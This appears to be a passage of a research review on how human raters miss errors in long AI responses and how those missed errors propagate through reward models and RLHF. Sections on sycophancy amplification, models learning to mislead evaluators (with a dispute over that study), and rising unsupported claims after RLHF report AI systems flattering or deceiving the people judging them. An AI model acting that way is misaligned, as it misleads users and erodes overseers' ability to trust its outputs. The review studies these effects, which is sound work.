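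The errors were also unusual because the conclusion contradicted the reasoning, so a participant could catch them without knowing anything about the subject. One wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A reader can't catch a wrong year in the fifth paragraph of a history response this way. Even the longest answer takes less than 40 seconds to read at an average speed and is about half as long as an average HelpSteer3 response.

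In an earlier experiment, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) varied the length of the evidence given for the same answers (*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*). Crowdworkers each judged 40 answers from a question-answering system that was right half the time. They earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Some read or heard a single Wikipedia sentence that contained the answer, and others read or heard the whole 100-token passage around it (a token is a word or part of a word). Each combination of length and format (text or speech) had 75 crowdworkers.

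Listeners judged 75.6 per cent of answers correctly with the sentence and 70.4 per cent with the passage, a statistically significant drop. Readers' accuracy rose from 74.7 per cent with the sentence to 77.6 per cent with the passage. The paper describes the longer version as more effective for readers, but this difference was not statistically significant. Readers accepted 32 per cent of wrong answers with the sentence and 30 per cent with the passage, so the extra text didn't make them noticeably easier to fool.

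Listeners can't slow down or go back, but raters in the mouse-tracking study by de Langis and colleagues reread part of the text in more than half of their comparisons. The result for listeners is therefore a poor guide to how people rate written responses, except perhaps when a deadline leaves no time to reread. The longer passage also contained more evidence, which could have helped people judge the answer and partly offset the harm from the extra length.

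González and colleagues also tested a summary that took about as long to hear as the single sentence but contained more information. Listeners who heard it were right 71.3 per cent of the time, closer to the result for the long passage than for the sentence, and they were more likely to call it long. A response can therefore be hard to check because it contains a lot of information, even if it isn't long.

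Careful people can find errors in somewhat longer texts if they know where to look. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) planted wrong names and reversed meanings in 50 clauses from summaries of science fiction stories. The summaries averaged about 230 words and the stories about 5,000. Freelancers who had passed a screening test judged 93 per cent of the altered and unchanged clauses correctly. But the researchers highlighted the clause to check, and the freelancers spent a median of 41 seconds on each one. At that rate, a 600-word response with forty claims would take about 27 minutes to check.

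The choice of raters made a large difference to accuracy. On a similar screening test, where guessing would score 50 per cent, freelancers with professional writing experience scored 90 per cent and crowdworkers with good approval ratings scored 62 per cent. A study that used freelancers for long texts and crowdworkers for short ones could easily find that accuracy rises with length.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) planted control items to catch careless raters. The raters missed 1 of 40 (2.5 per cent) when they judged whole documents and 5 of 128 (3.9 per cent) when they judged single sentences. These rates are too similar to show an effect of length, and the comparison is limited because control items are meant to be easy to spot.

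None of these experiments compared how often people find unmarked factual errors in short responses and in responses of 500 words or more. The experts in the DeepFact study worked with long research reports, but they judged only selected claims, and the study had no short reports for comparison.

### Agreement

Researchers who study long texts often don't report agreement. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found 44 in which people rated such summaries. In 33 of these, several people rated each summary, but only 12 reported how often the raters agreed.

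The most useful comparisons come from machine translation, where researchers can ask people to judge the same kind of text sentence by sentence or as a whole. For *On the Same Page?*, Castilho (2020) hired five professional translators to rate news articles that online systems had translated from English into Brazilian Portuguese. The translators rated single sentences of about 20 words and whole documents of about 330 words.

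In one task, translators chose the better of two translations, much as a rater chooses between two responses. They agreed less when judging documents than when judging sentences. Kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.22 on the first set of texts and from 0.29 to 0.19 on the second. The percentage of choices on which they agreed fell less, from 59 to 56 on the first set and from 53 to 47 on the second. Agreement on how much of the meaning a translation kept was also lower for documents, while agreement on fluency rose on one set and fell on the other.

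These results fit the claim that agreement falls with length, but they are weak evidence for it. Each pair of translators compared only 32 documents, and different pairs judged the sentences and the documents in each set. One translator, who rated sentences in one set and documents in the other, reported being distracted. Läubli and colleagues found lower agreement on meaning for documents than for sentences, but higher agreement on fluency.

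A follow-up study helps explain why whole documents might cause more disagreement. In *Towards Document-Level Human MT Evaluation* (Castilho, 2021), eight translators judged sentences on their own, sentences with the full text in view, and whole documents. The table shows their agreement (kappa) on which of two translations was better.

| What the translators judged | First set of texts | Second set of texts |
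|---|---|---|
| Single sentences, shown alone | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Single sentences, with the full text in view | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Whole documents, one choice each | −0.03 | 0.14 |

Showing translators more text on the screen made no consistent difference when they judged one sentence at a time. Agreement almost disappeared when they had to make a single choice for the whole document. They made that choice straight after judging every sentence in it, so skimming probably doesn't explain the drop. They probably disagreed about how to weigh good sentences against bad ones. One translator said that scoring texts with many mistakes "took some calculations", and another didn't know whether good sentences should outweigh mistranslated key words.

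There were only 14 documents, so the figures in the last row are very uncertain. But if the explanation is right, it applies to preference labels, which also reduce a long text to a single choice. Asking raters for finer judgments might then raise agreement even if they read no more carefully.

The same study shows that raters can agree because they have all missed the same error. In a speech by Michelle Obama at a girls' school in London, the system translated "Thank you so much" as "Muito obrigado", the form a man would use. Translators who saw the sentence alone all gave it full marks, while those who saw the rest of the speech could find the error. Translators who saw "We love you" alone also all gave its translation full marks. Those with the full text found a problem but disagreed about how much of the meaning had been lost. The extra text made the judgments more accurate but reduced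 agreement.

Agreement doesn't have to fall as sentences get longer. In *HUME* (2016), annotators judged how well a translation preserved each unit of meaning in a sentence. Agreement (kappa) was between 0.6 and 0.7, with no discernible drop for longer sentences. Working through a set of units may have helped, because annotators didn't have to decide which parts of the sentence to check.

In *The Next Chapter* (2023), three crowdworkers scored each story on qualities such as coherence and fluency. Agreement was highest for a set of five-sentence stories and lowest for a set of stories over 20 sentences long. But the long stories came from a news dataset, so they differed in content as well as length. The researchers also noticed that some crowdworkers were much stricter about grammar than others, which would cause disagreement at any length.

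Sometimes agreement is so close to chance that length could hardly reduce it further. In *A Novel ILP Framework for Summarizing Content with High Lexical Variety* (2018), crowdworkers compared summaries, and their individual judgments matched the majority 50.3 per cent of the time for summaries of students' comments, 47.6 per cent for reviews and 46.3 per cent for news. Random clicking would give 45.7 per cent. The researchers suggest that long summaries are hard to compare, and the review summaries ran to around 200 words. But 39 of the 160 crowdworkers failed quality checks, so careless work could also explain much of the low agreement.

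*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against the claim that agreement falls as texts get longer. Three annotators scored 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (completely objective) to 100 (completely subjective). The texts ranged from 100 to 6,000 characters, so the longest were about as long as a whole HelpSteer3 comparison. The annotators often disagreed, and some texts got scores at opposite ends of the scale, but the size of the disagreement had almost no correlation with length in characters, words or sentences.

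Judging subjectivity differs from checking facts. An annotator can often tell from the first few paragraphs that an article is an opinion piece, and the rest is unlikely to change that judgment, but finding a wrong year in the fifth paragraph requires reading that paragraph. The researchers also left out longer texts, partly because annotators might forget the beginning and base their score on the ending. Annotators in a pilot had said that longer texts needed more focus, so they may have worked harder on these texts without disagreeing more.

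The analysis of length may also have covered only part of the dataset. Gailit and colleagues report a correlation of −0.09 between annotators' confidence and their disagreement, with a p-value of 0.125. Those numbers fit a sample of about 300 texts, whereas the same correlation in 1,000 texts would give a p-value below 0.01. If the analysis of length used the same sample, it could have missed a weak relationship.

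### What else changes with length

Long and short responses usually differ in more than length. They contain different numbers of errors, for a start, which can change both accuracy and agreement even if raters are equally good at spotting each one. Suppose raters tick a box when they find any error, and each rater independently has a 30 per cent chance of finding any given error. If a response has m errors, the chance that a rater ticks the box is:

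q = 1 − 0.7^m

Two raters agree if both tick the box or neither does, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². The table shows how this probability changes as the number of errors grows.

| Errors in the response | Chance that a rater ticks the box | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 58% |
| 2 | 51% | 50% |
| 4 | 76% | 64% |
| 8 | 94% | 89% |

Accuracy rises with the number of errors, because ticking the box is always right here. Agreement falls slightly and then rises steeply, even though a rater still misses 70 per cent of the errors in every row. A real example comes from Castilho's first study, where translators recorded whether a text had any error at all. They agreed on 60 and 76 per cent of sentences in the two sets, but on 100 and 90 per cent of documents. Agreeing on documents was easy because almost every one contained at least one error.

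Longer responses also tend to answer harder prompts. A question about the causes of a war gets a longer answer than one about a capital city, and it leaves more room for reasonable people to disagree. Subject matter alone can have a large effect on agreement. When Krishna and colleagues asked three people to judge each clause of a summary, kappa was 0.74 for science fiction stories and 0.53 for biomedical articles, even though the biomedical summaries and the articles they summarised were slightly shorter on average.

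Another possible difference is how close the two responses are in quality. Two strong systems may both write long, competent reports, giving raters little reason to prefer one. Hwang and colleagues tested this by recalculating how often their experts agreed for different groups of systems.

| Systems included | Comparisons on which experts agreed |
|---|---|
| Two most different in quality | 73.1% |
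| Three spread across the range | 64.1% |
| All six | 55.0% |
| Three best | 57.0% |
| Two best | 55.3% |

The experts agreed on almost three-quarters of comparisons between the best and worst systems, but on little more than half of those between the two best. This 18-point difference may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same experts' rankings to decide which systems were best and worst. The difference appeared even though the researchers didn't vary the length of the reports, so a study that compared long reports from similar systems with short answers from very different ones could find a large drop in agreement that had nothing to do with reading burden.

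Individual raters also seem less consistent when two responses are close in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had called one response "much better" preferred it again three days later in 34 of 46 comparisons (74 per cent). When they had called it "slightly better", they preferred it again in 17 of 29 (59 per cent). With so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance. Neither this study nor the one by Hwang and colleagues breaks agreement down by length, so they show how much closeness might matter but not whether long responses are closer in quality.

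Agreement can also depend on how good the responses are. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of trained annotators scored Korean responses from 1 to 5. They gave the same score 52 per cent of the time, and agreed most often on the worst responses and least often on the best. If better responses tend to be longer, agreement will fall with length even if length has no effect of its own.

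Better responses are often longer, at least in some fields. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which tests ways of judging legal work, used outputs created to differ in quality, and quality was strongly correlated with length. The paper estimates that length was associated with about 66 per cent of raters' above-chance preference for the better outputs. It doesn't treat all of this as bias, because good legal work often has to cover exceptions and details. Because of this correlation, statistically adjusting for quality doesn't isolate the effect of length. If nearly all the good outputs are long and nearly all the bad ones are short, the data contain too few short good outputs and long bad ones to compare.

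Time is the last major difference. Under a fixed deadline, accuracy on longer responses could fall only because raters run out of time, and it might recover if they had more. Friedman and colleagues didn't record how long participants took, so they can't say whether people read the longer answers more slowly, more quickly or with less attention.

### An experiment that would isolate length

Researchers could separate length from these other differences by planting the same error in the same answer and changing only the amount of text around it. They might start with a 150-word answer about the Suez Canal that gives 1867 as its opening year, then add true sentences around it to make versions of 300, 600 and 1,200 words. A matching set would give the correct year, 1869, to show how often raters report an error that isn't there. Each rater would see only one version of the answer. The experiment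 would also need many topics, so that one error that was unusually easy to spot couldn't decide the result.

The added sentences must not make the error easier to find. A reader who learns that construction began in 1859 and took ten years can work out that 1867 is wrong. If only the longer versions included those facts, the error would be easier to find in them, much as the population figures exposed Theta's mistake about Brazil.

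It would help to use two kinds of filler: repetition, which adds reading but no new claims, and new facts, which also give raters more to check. If only the new facts make raters miss the wrong year more often, the main problem is that raters have more claims than they can check. If repetition does just as much harm, the main problem is probably the amount of reading.

The position of an error matters because raters tend to skip more text towards the end of a response. If researchers put all the filler before the error, it would appear later in longer responses, and they would be testing position as well as length. They should place the error near the beginning, middle and end equally often at every length.

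Raters would also need different time limits. One group could have five minutes for every version, a second could have time in proportion to the word count, and a third could take as long as they liked for hourly pay. If accuracy fell only in the first group, the deadline would be the cause, and projects could fix the problem by allowing more time for longer responses. If accuracy also fell in the third group, more time alone wouldn't be enough. Raters might be getting tired, losing interest or deciding too early that the response was reliable, and the time they chose to spend would help distinguish these explanations.

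Researchers could measure agreement in the same experiment by pairing each version with the same rival response and asking raters which they prefer. Raters should mark any sentences they think are false only after choosing, because asking for errors first would make them read more carefully than usual. The researchers could then see whether agreement on the choice changes along with the share of raters who find the wrong year. They should analyse the two kinds of filler separately, since raters may reasonably prefer a response with useful extra facts and dislike one that repeats itself.

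The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose raters find the error 50 per cent of the time in the shortest version and 40 per cent in a longer one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 390 independent judgments at each length, and more if each rater judged several topics. The 24 participants in the study by Friedman and colleagues made 168 judgments of wrong answers across all three lengths.

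## What happens when models are trained on these judgments?

A missed error can affect more than the rating itself, because developers train models on these ratings. The harm depends on how often raters miss errors and whether they keep missing the same kinds.

### From a missed error to a trained model

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response is correct and the other is more detailed but contains a factual error. Raters miss the error in 60 pairs and choose the more detailed response in 70 per cent of those. In the other 40 pairs, they catch the error and always choose the correct response. The response with the error therefore gets 42 of the 100 preference labels, and the correct one gets 58.

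If raters miss errors at random, with a 60 per cent chance of missing any one error, the reward model learns that correct responses win slightly more often. Under the usual formula for reward models, a 58 per cent win rate gives the correct response a lead of 0.32 points, so training favours correct responses only weakly.

But suppose the 60 missed errors are all wrong dates in the middle of a long response, which these raters never notice, and the 40 they catch are all glaring. The totals are the same, but the reward model can now learn to score the two kinds of error differently. Responses with glaring errors always lose, while detailed responses with a buried wrong date win 70 per cent of the time, which gives them a lead of 0.85 points. The reward model can learn this without recognising the wrong date, by rewarding the detail that raters approved of. More labels from the same raters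 would only reinforce the mistake.

The last step is to train the model that writes responses. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step, in which the chance of each response after training is proportional to:

(chance before training) × e^(βr)

Here r is the response's reward, and β is how strongly the developer trains for reward rather than keeping the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose a model, before training, writes the detailed response with the wrong date 20 per cent of the time and the correct response 80 per cent of the time. The table shows the effect of a 0.85-point lead for the wrong response.

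| Strength of training (β) | Share of responses with the wrong date |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 4 | 88% |

Raters chose the response with the wrong date in 70 per cent of these pairs, but after strong training the model gives the wrong date 88 per cent of the time. The result also depends on how often the model made the error before training. If it originally got the date wrong in only one response in a thousand, the strongest training in the table raises that to about 3 per cent.

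Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user's false belief. For each prompt that stated such a belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When they had a model write several responses to these prompts and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common as the number of candidates grew. On the remaining prompts, the same procedure made agreement less common.

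The researchers offer two possible reasons why raters might reward agreement. Raters may like supportive answers even when they know the user is wrong, or they may share the user's false belief and see nothing to correct. In the second case, raters miss the error because they lack the knowledge to spot it. The researchers suspect this is more common when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, as on Chatbot Arena, but they didn't test this. They also didn't examine the labels behind the reward models, so the experiment supports the last step of the mechanism better than the first.

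### What reward models learn from the labels

Reward models can turn a modest preference in the labels into a much more consistent one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied four reward models trained on the same public data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, the response with a list was labelled the better one in 65.5 per cent of the pairs where only one response used a list format. The researchers then made pairs of responses with roughly the same content, one of them formatted as a list, and the reward models scored the list higher in 89.5 per cent of these pairs.

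This increase doesn't necessarily mean that the reward models learned badly. A reward model that had learned the raters' 65.5 per cent preference for lists perfectly would score every list about 0.64 points higher than an otherwise equal response. A developer who always picked the higher score would then choose the list every time, although raters chose it only about two-thirds of the time. People who judged some of the rewritten pairs also tended to prefer the lists, and disagreed with the reward models on only about 15 per cent of those pairs.

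However, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people about jargon and vague wording more than half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may escape criticism in training data because they are harder to prove wrong. If so, raters who catch some false dates but let vague claims pass would teach a model to avoid giving dates.

Reward models also favour confident wording, and Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive responses. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to high-confidence responses regardless of quality. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including some of the best available, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge. When the correct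 answer included the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

Developers can change how a reward model treats length without making it better at recognising errors. Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers to school maths problems, averaging 184 words, with correct ones that were either about as long or padded to 477 words. An older reward model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove a preference for length, overcorrected and were less likely to pick a correct answer when it was padded. The researchers didn't train any models with these rewards, so their results don't show how much of either bias would reach the responses that users see.

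Accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, may not reveal bad labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly reversed some of the labels in a public preference dataset. Reversing 10 per cent lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. To halve the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses, Wu had to reverse about 16 per cent of the labels for the small model and 33 per cent for a larger one. Reversing the 30 per cent of labels on the closest pairs almost destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30 per cent on the clearest pairs left most of it intact.

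With half the labels reversed, the data contained no information about which response was better. A reward model trained on this data still tended to score longer responses higher, and the correlation was stronger than for the model trained on the original labels (0.39 against 0.16). When Wu used the model trained on the half-reversed labels to pick the best of up to 64 responses, its scores for its picks kept rising with the number of responses, but the model trained on the original labels scored those picks no higher than random ones.

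Random reversals are an optimistic model of missed errors, because they weaken a preference without creating a consistent one in the opposite direction. Errors that raters consistently miss can create an opposite preference, as in the example of the buried dates. These errors may also be harder to detect, because a reward model tested on labels from the same raters scores higher when it reproduces their mistakes.

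### Judging a model before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's outputs before and after this kind of training. In one task, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

The researchers hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors. These evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. Ten students with programming experience judged programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know whether an output came from the original model or the trained one, and nobody judged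 the same problem twice.

For the reading questions, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of answers to this kind of question and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests. The table shows the false positive rate on problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

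| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the model was right, but it made the model's wrong outputs more convincing. With the first reward model, evaluators' overall error rate on questions rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than chance. Depending on the setup, between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, so the rise was not due to just a few people.

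Reduced effort doesn't explain the rise either. People judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. On questions, raters used the full three minutes for both versions. This gives no sign that they started to rush, though the time limit would have hidden any wish to spend longer. Monitoring completion times alone would not have revealed that raters were missing more errors.

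Skimming could still help explain why the false positive rate was already over 40 per cent before training. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,750 words, which takes almost 16 minutes to read at an average speed, so evaluators had time to read about a fifth of it. The source passage was the long text, not the response, so the experiment doesn't measure how many errors people miss because a response is long. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters, and are now several generations old.

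To check whether the reward was responsible, the researchers also trained models with rewards for true correctness. These models became more accurate. In a test on 160 of the original 250 problems, the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards.

### A dispute about the reading task

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this experiment and found that the reward models were not given the passages, so they could score whether an argument sounded right but not whether it matched the text. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage, which for 86 to 88 per cent of questions didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The model could therefore do little to raise its reward except argue more persuasively.

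Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer model that could take in the whole passage. They also gave the reward model the passage and told the newer model to reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed at about 50 per cent in the original experiment. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

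Wen and colleagues said they limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators can't check everything either. That is a reasonable defence of the reward model, because a person with three minutes can't read most of a 5,000-token passage. It is less convincing for the model in training, because a developer would normally want that model to see the text it has to answer questions about. Without the text, the model couldn't earn reward by being right more often.

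The critics tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't shown that people would judge the retrained model's wrong answers more accurately. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had also been cut short, but they didn't retrain that model. The original figures still show how often people accepted persuasive wrong answers, but they are a poor estimate of how much ordinary training would increase that rate, particularly when the model has enough information to learn the right answer.

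Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the broader idea that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

### Does training make models more assertive?

If raters miss more errors in assertive responses, training on their judgments could make models more assertive without making them more accurate. Hosking and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, to Command 52B, a commercial model from Cohere. Among responses with similar quality scores, Llama 2's sounded more assertive. The researchers suggest that RLHF may have increased Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality.

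They call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak. The two models came from different companies and differed in size and training data, any of which could affect how assertive they sound. Command had also been fine-tuned on human preference scores, though not with RLHF, so both models had been trained on human judgments. A better test would train one of two identical copies of a model with RLHF and leave the other unchanged. The comparison does show that quality and assertiveness don't have to rise together, since Command got similar quality scores with a less assertive tone.

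*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer to the proper test because it compares a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80 per cent of responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48 per cent increase. On marketplace tasks, four kinds of misleading language also became much more common, including claims without evidence. This shows that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together, but not that raters missed the misleading parts, since they may have noticed them and not minded.

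### When automatic checks replace raters

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes training on tasks where a program can check the answer. A verifier replaces the reward model and gives 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A wrong answer scores 0 however persuasive its explanation, so a rater's missed errors can't influence this part of training.

Automatic checks can still encourage overconfidence. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model with a 10 per cent chance of being right gets a higher expected reward by guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) addresses this by having the model state its confidence and rewarding both correct answers and accurate confidence.

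Checking the final answer also leaves the rest of the response unchecked. A model could solve a maths problem correctly, add a false claim about the history of the theorem it used, and still earn the full reward. A 600-word history of the Suez Canal may have no single final answer to check.

Models can rate long responses in place of people. According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), the labels in two widely used public datasets, UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture, come from models of roughly GPT-4's ability. A model judge doesn't get tired or run out of time as a person does, but it can have biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic preferred a sycophantic version of a response in about 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

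It is hard to tell how much human raters' missed errors affect the newest models. *Honesty over Accuracy* notes that the developers of leading reasoning models use reinforcement learning but haven't documented their reward functions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reward still comes from human labels.

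## What helps raters find errors in long responses?

A project can give its raters more time or money, smaller pieces of text, a different rating form, help from software, or responses that are easier to check. A rater may not notice an error, may not recognise it, or may notice it but discount it, and few of these remedies help equally in all three cases. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign a remedy and compare people's judgments with known answers, but many studies measure only speed or agreement.

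### More time and better pay

Few researchers have varied how long people get to check a text. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), crowdworkers answered a question after a short look at a passage, in some cases with written arguments about the answer. Some said 60 seconds was too short to read the arguments, so the researchers tried 90 seconds and then 120. The longer limits raised accuracy only slightly, and mostly for people who had no arguments to read. Two minutes is still a tight deadline, so the result is weak evidence of how much ten minutes would help a rater who needs to look up facts.

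People do well at some tasks with very little time. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, asked crowdworkers whether documents were relevant to a search topic. The crowdworkers did best with 25 to 30 seconds per document, better than with no limit. Rahbariasl, in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, found no significant difference in quality between limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Noticing a wrong date takes closer reading than seeing what a document is about, which people can often do at a glance.

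Hurrying can also make people rely more on AI advice. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a pathology study, time pressure moved participants' estimates closer to the AI's, from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 means complete alignment. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure slightly lowered accuracy and made people worse at judging when to follow the advice.

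In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers each judged 20 claims with no time limit. Half the claims were false, and all came from a collection written to fool people. The correlation between time and accuracy was only 0.099, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Extra time may still help even when the correlation is this weak. Suppose an extra minute always raises accuracy by ten points. On easy claims, people who take one minute are right 70 per cent of the time, and those who take two are right 80 per cent. On hard claims, people who take two minutes are right 60 per cent of the time, and those who take three are right 70 per cent. If all four groups are the same size, average accuracy is 70 per cent at one, two and three minutes, and the correlation between time and accuracy is zero.

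Real tasks can be mixed in this way. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* found that quality rose with time on some items, fell on others and stayed flat on the rest. People also decide for themselves when to stop. Someone who knows the answer finishes quickly, while someone who is stuck carries on, so slow work can look bad even when the extra minutes helped. Researchers can avoid both problems by assigning time limits at random.

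Experiments with bonuses have mostly found small effects or none. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check single sentences from Gemini's responses. Some could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if at least 80 per cent of their ratings were correct. On sentences an AI fact-checker was unsure about, people offered the bonus were right 68.9 per cent of the time and the others 67.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bonus seemed to slow people down. It may also have helped with sentences the fact-checker got wrong, where accuracy was 67.1 per cent with the bonus and 61.4 per cent without, but that result was only just statistically significant.

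Beck and colleagues offered the most accurate tenth of their participants a 75p bonus on top of £1.95, but accuracy didn't improve. In a pilot for *ChatBench* (2025), accuracy was higher with a small bonus for each correct answer in 19 of 27 comparisons, but those participants were answering maths questions, not rating responses. The threat of losing money may do harm, as it made people slower and less accurate in the experiment on performance pressure.

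None of these experiments tested pay schemes in which raters earn nothing for time beyond a target, which are the schemes most likely to discourage checking. Jain and colleagues paid participants by the hour and told them to put quality before quantity, so they had little reason to rush. A better test would compare pay per task with uncapped hourly pay on the same long responses.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a theoretical paper on the time that AI saves, offers a way to compare the effects of higher stakes and easier checking. In its model, a worker stops checking when the errors that another minute would catch are no longer worth the time. In a simplified version, a response has a 40 per cent chance of containing an error, and a rater who checks for t minutes has an e^(−t/τ) chance of missing it, so a smaller τ means faster checking. If missing an error is as bad for the rater as losing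 c minutes of work, the best time to stop is when the chance that an error remains has fallen to τ/c.

| Search time (τ) | Cost of a miss (c) | Time spent checking | Chance an error gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 min | 20 min | 2.8 min | 20% |
| 4 min | 40 min | 5.5 min | 10% |
| 2 min | 20 min | 2.8 min | 10% |

In the model, doubling the stakes and doubling the speed of checking each halve the number of errors missed, but doubling the stakes takes twice as much of the rater's time as doubling the speed. A rater who loses nothing by missing an error has no reason to check. The model contains no data on real raters, but it shows why a project might gain more from making errors easier to find than from paying a bonus.

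### Rating sentence by sentence

Telling raters where to look can make checking easier. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 300 answers to 100 questions from real patients. Doctors wrote a third of the answers, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 wrote the rest. The answers were short, averaging 106 to 170 tokens depending on the source.

The researchers hired six physicians, and three of them rated each answer. They rated either the whole answer or up to six randomly chosen sentences, each highlighted within the full answer. The table shows their agreement, corrected for chance.

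| Quality rated | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

A physician can often judge whether a sentence is correct without reading the rest of the answer. Judging relevance depends more on the whole answer, and no single sentence can show that a warning is missing. The gain for risks is also unreliable, because a second way of scoring the sentence ratings gave only 0.27.

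Even the gain for correctness may be smaller than it looks. The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which corrects for chance as if a person choosing at random would pick each option equally often. It is therefore high whenever nearly every item gets the same rating, and almost all the sentences here were rated correct. If two physicians each marked a random 97 per cent of sentences as correct, they would agree on 94 per cent and score about 0.91, even though they agreed only by chance on which sentences were wrong. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so we can't tell from the study whether rating sentences helped physicians find more of them.

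The evidence is better that rating individual sentences reduces a bias against short answers. The doctors' answers were the shortest, and their average correctness score was 0.78 out of 1 when physicians rated whole answers but 0.99 when they rated individual sentences. GPT-4's score rose only from 0.92 to 0.98, and Llama's stayed at 0.93. When rating whole answers, physicians may have marked the doctors' answers down for saying less, although they were asked about correctness.

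Rating six sentences from an answer took 460 seconds on average, compared with 239 seconds for rating the answer as a whole. At about 77 seconds per sentence, rating every sentence in a forty-sentence response would take about 51 minutes. Bologna and colleagues found that rating just three sentences per answer took about as long as rating the whole answer. The three-sentence scores correlated strongly with the six-sentence scores (above 0.8), and for correctness they varied less between physicians than whole-answer scores did.

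A small sample of sentences gives a steady estimate of average quality but can miss a single serious error. If one sentence in a forty-sentence response is wrong, a random sample of three will include it only 7.5 per cent of the time. That may be acceptable for comparing two models over thousands of responses, but not for deciding whether one answer contains a dangerous dose. Some errors involve more than one sentence, such as two doses that are safe separately but not together, and raters could miss these even if they rated every sentence.

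### Rubrics, comparisons and the effort of reporting an error

Projects can also change the questions raters answer. *JudgmentBench* compared two common types of question using 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to write outputs of excellent, good or intermediate quality. The lawyers either scored each output against a detailed rubric or chose the better of two outputs.

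Their choices matched the intended order of quality 66.9 per cent of the time, compared with 54.2 per cent for their rubric scores. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for a rubric score. The difference looked much larger once the researchers combined the judgments for each task. The average correlation with the intended order was then 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics.

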